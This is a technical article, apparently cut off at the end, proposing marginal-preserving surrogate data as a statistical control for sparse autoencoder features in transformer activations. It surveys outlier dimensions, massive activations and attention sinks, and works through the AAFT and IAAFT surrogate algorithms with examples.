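# Marginal-preserving surrogate data for heavy-tailed transformer activations

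## Activations, sparse dictionaries and the logic of a surrogate test

Surrogate data are artificial datasets that share chosen statistics with a real dataset and are otherwise random. Researchers in neuroscience, climate science and statistical physics use them to check whether a pattern in their data needs a complicated explanation or follows from something simple, such as how widely the values spread. Marginal-preserving surrogates apply this method to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They keep the distribution of values in each dimension of the network's internal vectors and, as closely as possible, the covariance between dimensions.

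Marginal-preserving surrogates are intended as a control for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activation vectors into candidate "features". A few dimensions with extreme values can produce output that looks like a set of features spread over many dimensions. A surrogate with the same extreme values but no such features gives a baseline for comparison. As far as a literature search can establish, the full procedure is a proposal that combines established methods, and no one has published a run on transformer activations.

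### The activation matrix

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a vector of d numbers. For example, d is 512 in Pythia-70M, a small open model used for many of the experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Stacking the vectors of n tokens gives the activation matrix, with one row per token and one column per dimension. For *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) built such matrices for the layers of three language models. Each matrix has a million rows, taken from randomly sampled positions in a public text corpus.

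The marginal of a dimension is the distribution of the values in its column. It does not depend on the order of the rows, so shuffling a column leaves its marginal unchanged. The covariance of dimensions j and k is the average over tokens of (xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ), where μⱼ and μₖ are the column means. It measures how the two columns vary together linearly. With 512 dimensions there are 131,328 distinct variances and covariances.

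Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a column's tails are. One subtracts the column's mean from each value, divides by the standard deviation, averages the fourth powers of the results and subtracts 3, so that a Gaussian column scores zero. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) applies this convention to the internal vectors of transformers. A column that holds zero at 999 of every 1,000 tokens and one fixed large value at the remaining token has an excess kurtosis of about 995, whatever the large value is, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The measure reflects only how much a few values dominate. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) uses it only for the magnitude of outliers and relies on separate statistics for how structured they are.

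Covariance does not capture every way two columns can depend on each other. Let x be a standard Gaussian, and let y equal x or −x at each token, depending on a fair coin toss. Then y is also Gaussian, and the covariance is zero because the products x² and −x² cancel on average. Yet the two columns always have the same absolute value. Their sum is zero at half of the tokens and 2x at the other half, which gives the direction x + y an excess kurtosis of 3. This dependence does not show up in the marginals or the covariance. Joint sparse structure is the same kind of dependence on a larger scale, with rarely active directions that each involve many dimensions.

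### Sparse autoencoders and what people infer from them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the encoder multiplies the vector x by a matrix M, adds an offset b and sets negative results to zero, which yields the coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b). The decoder adds up the dictionary's directions, weighted by these coefficients, to give x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …. Training adjusts M and b to make ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁ small. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients times a chosen weight α, and it drives most of them to zero. A dictionary feature is one entry, with its direction and its activation on each token. A dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation vector has dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*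 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 entries per dimension, or 73,728 entries for the model Gemma-2-2B.

The case for reading these entries as facts about the model rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning them to overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at a time. If the vectors arose this way, searching for sparse reconstructions should recover the network's own directions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a version of this. Suppose each vector is made up of at most K out of M well-behaved directions, and the inputs cover a rich enough variety of combinations. Then no dictionary can describe the vectors exactly with fewer than K entries per input, and any dictionary with fewer than M entries in total must use at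 least 2K of them on some inputs.

The theorem assumes that a sparse description exists, and the paper acknowledges that it does not prove the existence of such features. The paper also acknowledges that SAEs which differ only in their random seed learn different features. But in its own tests on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Korznikov and colleagues got less encouraging results in a synthetic experiment, where they built vectors from 3,200 known features with widely varying frequencies. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for 71 per cent of the variance.

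SAE features are also used in practical safety work. Anthropic tried them, among other tools, to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 in an alignment assessment, according to the model's system card (2026).

When activations have heavy tails, an SAE can lower its training loss by devoting an entry to a single spiky column. The entry points along that one coordinate, stays at zero for nearly all tokens and removes a large error whenever a spike occurs. It is an excellent sparse feature by the usual measures and may matter a great deal to the model, but it is not evidence of a direction spread over many dimensions. Good reconstruction cannot rule out such entries, and stability across dictionary sizes probably cannot either, since an SAE of any size gains from including them. Liu and Han found that the directions in public SAEs are considerably less Gaussian than random directions,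 although SAE training does not optimize for this. Joint sparse structure would explain their result, but entries along a few spiky columns would also explain at least part of it.

A surrogate test randomises the activation matrix itself, unlike existing controls. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomise the transformer's weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and Korznikov and colleagues freeze parts of the SAE at random values.

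### The test in four steps

Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, describe surrogate testing as a search for the least interesting explanation that the data cannot rule out. They illustrate it with a signal generated by a simple rule. Each value of a hidden series is 0.9 times the previous value plus Gaussian noise, and the signal is the rescaled cube of that series. The result is full of sudden bursts that could be mistaken for neurons firing in synchrony. A surrogate with the same distribution of values and the same correlation over time shows the same kind of bursts, so the bursts alone are not evidence of synchrony.

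1. State a null hypothesis, a description of how the data could have arisen without the structure of interest.
2. Generate M surrogate datasets that obey it.
3. Choose one number, the test statistic, that ought to be large if the structure is present, and compute it in the same way on the real data and on every surrogate.
4. Rank the M + 1 results and see where the real data fall.

Shuffling is the simplest way to carry out the second step. If the null hypothesis is that the columns of an activation matrix are independent, and the rows count as independent draws, one can shuffle each column separately. Moore and Altmann (2026), in *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions*, explain when this kind of scheme gives an exact test. The surrogate must be drawn uniformly at random from a set of datasets that are all equally likely under the hypothesis.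 The set must include the real data, and constructing it from any other member must give the same set. Shuffling meets these conditions, so the test is exact for any statistic and any sample size.

The p-value follows from a counting argument. If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset is one more draw of the same kind as the surrogates, and its statistic is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks (ties aside). Let b be the number of surrogates whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. The probability of a rank that high or higher is

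p = (1 + b) / (M + 1).

The smallest p-value the formula allows, with b = 0, is 1/(M + 1). With 18 surrogates that is 1/19, or about 0.053, so no result can reach the 5 per cent level. With 19 it is 1/20, or exactly 0.05, so a one-sided test needs at least 19 surrogates to reach p = 0.05. Schreiber and Schmitz give 39 for a two-sided test. More surrogates can increase the power to detect a real difference, but the minimum matters here because a statistic computed from an SAE may require training a new SAE on every surrogate.

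The two ones in (b + 1)/(M + 1) are necessary because b/M rejects a true null hypothesis too often, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 surrogates, b/M is at most 0.05 whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 2/21 under a true null hypothesis, nearly twice the intended rate. The problem gets worse when someone runs many tests at once. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero though none has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. The same arithmetic applied to each entry of a 131,072-entry dictionary gives about 131 false zeros. With the correct formula, the test needs no such allowance for a small M. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that such a Monte Carlo test is exact even though a finite set of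 draws only approximates the cut-off of the null distribution.

Schreiber and Schmitz advise against replacing the ranks with a count of standard deviations, since many statistics are far from Gaussian. They also caution that the analyst must not choose the statistic by looking for what makes the real data stand out, because tuning it to the real data makes the comparison unfair.

### Why matching the covariance is not enough

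The most obvious null hypothesis for activation vectors is that they are draws from a multivariate Gaussian distribution with the real mean μ and covariance Σ. A good argument for this choice is that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and in that sense adds no further assumptions. It is also easy to simulate. After factoring Σ as LLᵀ, one generates each row by filling a vector z with independent standard Gaussian numbers and computing μ + Lz. The result is a covariance-matched Gaussian surrogate. Every weighted sum of its columns is also Gaussian, so its excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, apart from sampling error.

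This fails on a constructed dataset with a million tokens and 512 independent columns. Of these columns, 511 are Gaussian with variance 1. The last is the spiky column from before, which is zero except at one token in a thousand, where its value is about 31.6, so its variance is also 1. The covariance matrix is the identity, up to sampling error, and by construction no feature involves more than one dimension.

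If the test statistic is the largest excess kurtosis of any column, it is about 995 on the real data and stays within a few hundredths of zero on the Gaussian surrogates. The real data rank first every time, so the test rejects the null hypothesis with p = 0.05 when there are 19 surrogates and p = 0.001 when there are 999.

Statistics based on an SAE are open to the same error. In the real data, one dictionary entry that points along the spiky column and fires at 0.1 per cent of tokens can reconstruct that column completely. In the surrogate the column is Gaussian, and an entry that fires equally rarely can account for only about 1.1 per cent of the variance in its direction, the share carried by the highest thousandth of Gaussian values. The column in this example holds 1/512 of the total variance, so the effect on overall reconstruction is slight. If the spike were ten times as high, the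 column would hold about 16 per cent of the total variance, and a single rarely active entry could reconstruct all of that share in the real data.

The rejection is technically correct, because the data are not Gaussian. The error is to take it as a sign of features spread over many dimensions, when one column's marginal accounts for the whole rejection. Extra surrogates only make this irrelevant finding look firmer. Spiky columns do occur in real transformers. Some have outlier dimensions, whose values far exceed those of other dimensions across many tokens, and massive activations, which are extreme values in a few fixed dimensions at a few tokens. Liu and Han had to scale every row to unit length before their analysis would run reliably. With such data, a test using covariance-matched Gaussian surrogates is likely to reject the Gaussian null whether or not any joint structure exists.

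### Putting the marginals into the null

The remedy is to make the marginals part of the null hypothesis, so that the surrogates have the same heavy tails as the data. Schreiber and Schmitz faced the same problem with time series, where the most obvious departure from a Gaussian process is usually a non-Gaussian distribution of values. They widened the null hypothesis to a Gaussian process transformed by an unknown invertible function, such as the cube in their burst example. The AAFT and IAAFT algorithms, which generate surrogates for this hypothesis, are still in use. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) uses IAAFT surrogates that keep the exact marginal of each electrode and approximately preserve its correlation over time.

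For an activation matrix, the corresponding hypothesis is that the data began as correlated Gaussian columns, and that a separate order-preserving function then gave each column its observed marginal. The null must also include the covariance. Shuffling each column separately would reproduce every marginal exactly but remove the correlations between columns, so a test could reject because of ordinary covariance.

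In the example with the spiky column, a marginal-preserving surrogate contains the same thousand spikes at the same height, but at different tokens. The largest excess kurtosis of a column is therefore the same in the data and every surrogate, and the formula gives p = 1. In the earlier coin-toss example, the columns are Gaussian and uncorrelated. The surrogate columns are too, but they are also independent. The excess kurtosis of x + y is close to 0 in each surrogate and 3 in the data. The test therefore rejects because of a dependence between the columns that does not follow from the marginals or the covariance.

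## Where heavy tails in transformer activations come from

Transformers produce heavy-tailed activation columns in at least four ways. Two are outlier dimensions and massive activations. A third is token-norm variation, which makes some rows longer than others and so widens the tails of every column. A fourth is a sparse feature that points partly along a dimension and can add a large value there whenever it is active. One column can show several of these together, and often the only way to tell which is to examine the other columns at the same tokens.

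Most of the measurements below concern the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output.

### Outlier dimensions

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied outlier dimensions because they wanted to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic, where one huge value forces coarse rounding on all the others. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25 per cent of layers and at 6 per cent or more of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 outlier values per 2,048-token sequence across all layers, all in the same six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the same number of random dimensions.

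An outlier dimension has large values of a single sign at many tokens, which does not necessarily give its column a heavy tail. If a column is zero at 94 per cent of tokens and holds one fixed large value at the other 6 per cent, its excess kurtosis is about 11.7. If the large value occurs at 75 per cent of tokens instead, the excess kurtosis is about −0.7, which is lighter than a Gaussian. If the column is large at every token, its mean accounts for most of its size. Outlier dimensions that become large at the same tokens are strongly correlated, so the covariance already captures much of their joint behaviour.

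### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described a rarer and more extreme pattern. It loosely defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the layer's output. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In LLaMA2-13B, they start at layer 4, in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and occur only at the first token. When Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 criterion to the same two models, they found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, none of which carried massive activations.

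In a single column, a massive activation looks like a rare spike of nearly fixed height. The largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of only 14.6. Across columns, the affected dimensions spike at the same tokens and in nearly the same proportion. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the full activation vectors of all high-norm tokens in a given model point in very similar directions, whatever the token or layer.

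A small calculation shows how strongly such spikes affect the usual statistics. Suppose a dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 at ordinary tokens and takes the value 1,000 at one token in 1,000. The column's mean is then 1, and its variance is

0.001 × 999² + 0.999 × (1 + 1²) ≈ 998 + 2 = 1,000.

So 0.1 per cent of the tokens account for 99.8 per cent of the variance, and the excess kurtosis is about 993. If the matrix has 511 other dimensions, each with variance 1, this one column accounts for about 66 per cent of the total variance, and the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, points almost exactly along it. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) observed this kind of concentration in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, where very few principal components accounted for 90 or 95 per cent of the variance. It coincided with dimensions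 of unusually large magnitude.

If a second dimension, also with variance 1 at ordinary tokens, takes the value −600 at the same spiking tokens, the correlation between the two dimensions is −0.998, even if they are independent at the other 99.9 per cent of tokens. The few spiking tokens therefore determine an entry of the covariance matrix that any surrogate has to match.

These numbers depend on how the analyst samples tokens. In LLaMA2-13B the spike occurs once per sequence. It adds about 400 to the variance of its column if the rows come from sequences of 4,096 tokens, and about 12,650 if they come from sequences of 128. Leaving out first tokens removes this contribution. The same effect may explain why Li and Subramani found maxima of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They recorded activations only at chosen words, which would miss a spike on a special start-of-text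 token.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that massive activations contribute little variance because they stay roughly constant across inputs. This holds when comparing the same position across prompts, but not for an activation matrix that mixes first tokens with ordinary ones, because the activations are roughly constant only across the tokens where they occur.

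### Size and growth in recent models

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 open checkpoints on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens. Of the 24 checkpoints in their main analysis, 20 met the 2024 definition of massive activations, and in 22 the largest value was in the residual stream. The maxima differed greatly between similarly sized models from different families.

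| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | Sun and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | Chen and colleagues |

The medians are not strictly comparable because the 2024 figures cover a layer's whole output, while the 2026 figures cover only the token with the peak. The peak in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a small part of the network, is 23 times lower than in the conventional Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in one other pair, but they caution that two pairs cannot establish a cause. For a surrogate, how often the spikes occur and how far they exceed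 the rest of their own column matter more than the maximum, because kurtosis ignores scale.

Massive activations develop during training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, examined public checkpoints from the whole of the Pythia models' training and found no massive activations at initialisation. By the end, the ratio of the largest to the median activation had reached 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion and 3,200 in the one with 12 billion. The ratio kept rising throughout training in middle layers, but peaked early and then fell in the first and last few layers.

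Chance largely determines which dimensions end up with the spikes. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. One run shared none of its three largest dimensions with either of the others. In the run they tracked in detail, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights towards zero, limits how large the spikes become. In their controlled runs, the peak magnitude scaled roughly as one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so four times the decay would roughly halve the peak.

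In hybrid models, the pattern also depends on the layer. These models alternate full attention, where every token can draw directly on all earlier tokens, with linear attention, which uses less compute because it compresses the past into a state of fixed size. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that the values spike just before each full-attention layer. The maximum fell in that position in at least 99.4 per cent of cases for all ten models in their main comparison. In one 1.3-billion-parameter design, the layers between spikes kept about 18 per cent of the spike height when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78 per cent when one in three did. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters. Neighbouring layers of a hybrid model can therefore have very different marginals.

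### Attention sinks, and whether the values are needed

Massive activations are closely tied to attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights must sum to one even when no token has useful information for the head. In trained models, much of the weight then goes to the first token or to punctuation. Such a token is called an attention sink. The head's output is a weighted average of "value" vectors, one per token. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that if most of the weight falls on a token with a very short value vector, the output is also short, and the head barely changes the representation.

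*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how a massive activation can mark a token as a sink. In a few early layers, the feed-forward block strongly amplifies one input direction, and a token that aligns with it receives enormous values. These values persist because later layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it. Before each attention step, a normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square. For a vector of 4,096 numbers that are all small except for two at the LLaMA2-7B averages for massive activations, about 2,557 and −1,507, the root mean square is about 46. The two massive values become roughly 55 and −32, while a typical value of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004. The attention layer therefore receives nearly the same vector whichever token has the massive values, and computes nearly the same key from it. Heads can learn to give that key a high weight.

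Attention sinks and massive activations can still each occur without the other. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* cites a change to the attention formula that removes sinks but leaves massive activations. McClendon and colleagues cite a change to gradient flow that removes massive activations but leaves sinks.

Researchers disagree about whether models need these values, but deletion experiments suggest that they do. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-13B to zero at a single layer, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average value left perplexity at 4.88, so the model relies on them as constants that carry no information about the particular input. In hybrid models, Su and colleagues found that deleting the four largest coordinates at the input of each full-attention layer reduced mean accuracy by 21.9 to 63.6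 per cent.

Training experiments support the other side. Sun and colleagues themselves found that massive activations do not form when attention has explicit, learnable bias terms. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes a modified architecture whose activation kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a Llama baseline throughout 420 billion tokens of training. *S2D* (2026) describes the extreme magnitudes as preventable artefacts of the optimiser and reports that suppressing them maintained or improved accuracy.

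These results are compatible, because deletion can show that a finished model depends on its massive activations even if another model could be trained to do without them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* reports the evidence that is hardest to interpret. It tested the theory that massive activations compensate for a residual stream with too many functions by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their output. At 290 million parameters, an outlier still formed in the protected channel. It was about a quarter of the usual size relative to the median dimension, but more concentrated on the first token. This counts against the theory, but the same paper found that normalising attention's queries and keys shrank the outlier just as much at a similar loss, so the outlier's usual size, at least, appears to be unnecessary. A surrogate has to keep the marginals whether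 or not the spikes are useful, because they distort a Gaussian comparison equally in both cases.

### Variation in token norm

The third source acts on rows. Suppose each row is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a positive factor s that varies from token to token. Every column then has an excess kurtosis of

3 × (E[s⁴] / E[s²]² − 1),

where E denotes the average over tokens. If s is 3 at a tenth of the tokens and 1 elsewhere, this comes to about 5.3. No single column stands out, and every other direction in the space has the same excess kurtosis. Across columns, large values of either sign tend to occur at the same tokens, a dependence that the covariance does not capture and that a surrogate test can mistake for sparse features.

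Papers differ widely on how much norms vary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* found tightly concentrated norms in seven models, using 40 prompts per model and averages over layers. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) looked at individual positions. It found the largest effect at the first token in Llama and Qwen models, while Gemma models varied more across many layers, which the paper attributes to where Gemma models apply normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium is close to ten times that of other tokens, and that the difference largely disappears in a version without layer normalisation.

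The first token's vector is often long only because it contains massive activations, since two huge coordinates are enough to make the whole vector long. Recomputing the norm without the few largest columns shows whether those columns account for the length. Heavy tails in the norm can also extend beyond the first token. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) measured small "looped" language models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. In one 44-million-parameter version, the median norm was 2,986, but the mean was 63,347 and 1 per cent of tokens exceeded 342,000. A different way of reading out the predictions kept every norm below 400.

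### Sparse features that load on a dimension

The last source is the features that sparse autoencoders are meant to find. If a feature has direction f and strength a at some token, it adds a × fⱼ to column j. A feature that points along a single dimension produces rare spikes in one column, as a massive activation can, while a feature spread evenly over d dimensions adds only a/√d to each.

Spreading a feature evenly over many columns leaves almost no trace of its heavy tail in the marginals. For example, suppose a feature fires at one token in 1,000 with strength 72, spread evenly over 512 independent Gaussian columns with variance 1. Each column moves by about 3.2 at those tokens, and its excess kurtosis rises only from 0 to about 0.1. Along the feature's own direction, the excess kurtosis is about 700. A surrogate that preserves the marginals therefore lacks the feature, and comparing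 the real activations with the surrogate can detect it. A feature along a single axis, like the earlier spiky column, survives in the surrogate.

### Why the coordinate axes matter

The design of the residual stream gives no obvious reason for real activations to have spiky columns. Layers read from and write to the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to compensate and, apart from small details of normalisation, get a model that computes the same function. Because this design favours no set of axes, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) expected large features to spread over many coordinates, and asked in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why they do not.

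Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis across the coordinates of each token and averaged it over tokens. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of zero. In a 200-million-parameter model the excess kurtosis was far above zero, but randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly zero. A version of the model with rotation-independent normalisation had tails at least as heavy, which ruled out layer normalisation as the cause. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the heavy tails disappeared from the residual stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for computation.

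That left Adam, a standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, which ties learning to the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. A later LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the idea by training 12-million-parameter models on simple stories with two optimisers. Excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero using gradient descent with momentum. The post calls this conclusive, which is too strong for one small model and dataset, but results from larger runs support it. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens without Adam and without the usual outliers. They also found that Adam's rescaling in Pythia-410m stops weight decay from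 shrinking the large dimensions, which the raw gradients would be far too weak to do.

Changing the optimiser during fine-tuning seems to matter much less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with a newer optimiser, Muon. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight tasks, higher on two and about equal on the other two. This is unsurprising if the large dimensions settle early in pretraining, as they did in the Pythia run.

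Kurtosis figures from this literature do not transfer directly to the columns of an activation matrix. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes kurtosis across the coordinates of one token, and *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compares the overall sizes of different neurons. Suppose one of 1,280 coordinates is Gaussian with mean 60 and variance 1, and the others are standard Gaussian. The excess kurtosis across a token's coordinates is then about 690, yet every column is exactly Gaussian. A marginal-preserving surrogate depends on the kurtosis within each column, across tokens, which has to be measured separately.

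## Amplitude-adjusted surrogates for time series

Methods for building surrogates that keep heavy-tailed values come from time-series analysis. A time series is a single column whose order matters, so the surrogate has to preserve both the marginal and the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between the series and a delayed copy of itself. A surrogate for an activation matrix has to preserve the covariance between columns instead of the autocorrelation. This section covers the time-series methods in detail because researchers have spent three decades documenting how they fail.

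Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, arrange the standard algorithms in a hierarchy, from random shuffling to phase randomisation to amplitude adjustment. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, so the useful methods start with phase randomisation.

### Phase randomisation

One can write any series of N numbers as a sum of waves with different frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform

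Sₖ = (1/√N) Σₙ sₙ e^(i2πkn/N)

gives each frequency k an amplitude |Sₖ|, which is the size of the wave, and a phase, which is its position in time. The squared amplitudes form the power spectrum. By the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, the power spectrum determines the autocorrelation at every delay, and the phases have no effect on it. To randomise everything except the autocorrelation, one therefore keeps the amplitudes, draws a new phase αₖ for each frequency uniformly between 0 and 2π, and transforms back:

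s̄ₙ = (1/√N) Σₖ e^(iαₖ) |Sₖ| e^(−i2πkn/N).

The phases at k and −k must be opposite in sign for the surrogate to be real-valued. Each new value is a sum of many waves with random phases, so the surrogate's marginal is usually close to Gaussian, whatever the marginal of the original data. Phase randomisation is the time-series counterpart of the covariance-matched Gaussian surrogate, and it likewise fails to reproduce the marginal of spiky data.

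The Fourier transform also treats the series as if its end were joined to its beginning. If the first and last values differ greatly, the join contains a jump, and randomising the phases spreads that jump over the whole surrogate as fast fluctuations. *Constrained randomization of time series data* (Schreiber, 1998) gives a 160-point example in which the correlation between neighbouring values was 0.92 in the data but only 0.85 in a Fourier-based surrogate. The usual remedy is to trim the series until its ends match. In another example, Schreiber and Schmitz removed the artefact by cutting 1,500 points to 1,350.

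### One pass of AAFT

The amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (AAFT) restores the marginal. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, introduced it for the null hypothesis that an unknown increasing function has distorted a Gaussian series. The algorithm tries to undo the distortion, randomises the Gaussian series and then applies the distortion again:

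1. Draw N Gaussian random numbers and arrange them in the same rank order as the data.
2. Randomise the phases of this Gaussian series.
3. Arrange the data's own values in the rank order of the result.

The third step is rank remapping. If c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ c_N are the sorted data values, the surrogate's value at time n is c_rank(n), where rank(n) is the rank of the phase-randomised series' value at time n.

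The table below follows six numbers through one pass. For simplicity the Gaussian values are rounded and symmetric.

| Stage | n = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Ranks of the data | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Gaussian values in that order | −1.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| After phase randomisation | 0.96 | −0.14 | −1.05 | −1.11 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
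| New ranks | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| AAFT surrogate | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The Gaussian series in the third row is a sum of three waves, with periods of six, three and two steps and heights of 1.133, 0.231 and 0.167. Phase randomisation keeps the heights and moves the waves. With randomly chosen phases of 40°, 250° and 0°, the new series is

1.133 cos(60°n + 40°) + 0.231 cos(120°n + 250°) + 0.167 cos(180°n).

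The surrogate contains the same six values as the data, so its marginal is exact, but its autocorrelation is only approximate. With the ends joined, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.40 in both Gaussian series, 0.31 in the data and 0.25 in the surrogate. Some power has moved from the two slower waves to the fastest. From slowest to fastest, the three waves have powers of 22.2, 3.2 and 2.7 in the data and 21.5, 2.2 and 6.0 in the surrogate.

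AAFT does tend to err in this direction, although a single draw cannot establish that. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, compared 4,096 measurements of a sleeping patient's breath rate with 19 AAFT surrogates. The surrogates had too little power at the main peak and too much at lower and higher frequencies. This bias comes from the first step, which replaces the data values with a finite set of Gaussian draws. The replacement shifts each value slightly, and these errors are almost independent from one moment to the next. They therefore have a nearly flat spectrum, which flattens the spectrum of the whole series. The bias disappears as N grows, but it can be serious for short or strongly correlated series.

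### IAAFT: repeating the correction

Schreiber and Schmitz proposed correcting the spectrum and the marginal in turn until neither correction changes much. Their iterated algorithm (IAAFT) stores the sorted data values c and the data's Fourier amplitudes |Sₖ|. It starts from a random shuffle of the data or an AAFT surrogate, then repeats the two corrections.

The spectral step computes the Fourier transform of the current series r⁽ⁱ⁾, keeps its phases ψₖ and replaces its amplitudes with those of the data:

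s⁽ⁱ⁾ₙ = (1/√N) Σₖ e^(iψₖ) |Sₖ| e^(−i2πkn/N).

The rank step then puts back the data's values:

r⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ₙ = c_rank(s⁽ⁱ⁾ₙ).

Each step disturbs what the other has just corrected. The algorithm stops when the spectral step no longer changes the order of the values, because the rank step then returns the same series again. This happens at once in the six-number example, where the spectral step changes the AAFT surrogate to 8.96, 2.17, 0.55, 0.52, 2.49 and 5.31. The order is unchanged, so the rank step returns 9, 2, 1, 0, 3 and 5, and the error in the autocorrelation remains. A longer series has far more possible arrangements and usually comes much closer to the target autocorrelation.

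The user can therefore choose between the series after the last rank step, which has the exact marginal and an approximate spectrum, and the series after the last spectral step, which has the exact spectrum but values that only approximate the data's. The same paper reports results for the cube of a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is 0.7 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise. The relative error in the spectrum started at about 0.2, fell roughly in proportion to 1/i after i iterations, and levelled off at a value that decreased like 1/√N. AAFT's error never fell below 0.015, even with 32,768 points. For a chaotic process, the error fell exponentially with iteration, and Schreiber and Schmitz had no theory of what sets the rate.

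Current users set their own stopping rules. *The Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), on forecasting, stops when the relative change in the amplitudes falls below a tolerance. *Where should the null live?* (2026), on air pollution in Chile, allows at most 30 iterations and gives a formula for the remaining spectral error. Reporting that error is better, since an iteration count alone does not show how closely the spectra match.

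### How often a true null hypothesis is rejected

A small error in the spectrum matters if the test statistic responds to it. To see how much, Schreiber and Schmitz ran tests on data that satisfied the null hypothesis by construction. They generated series of 2,048 points from

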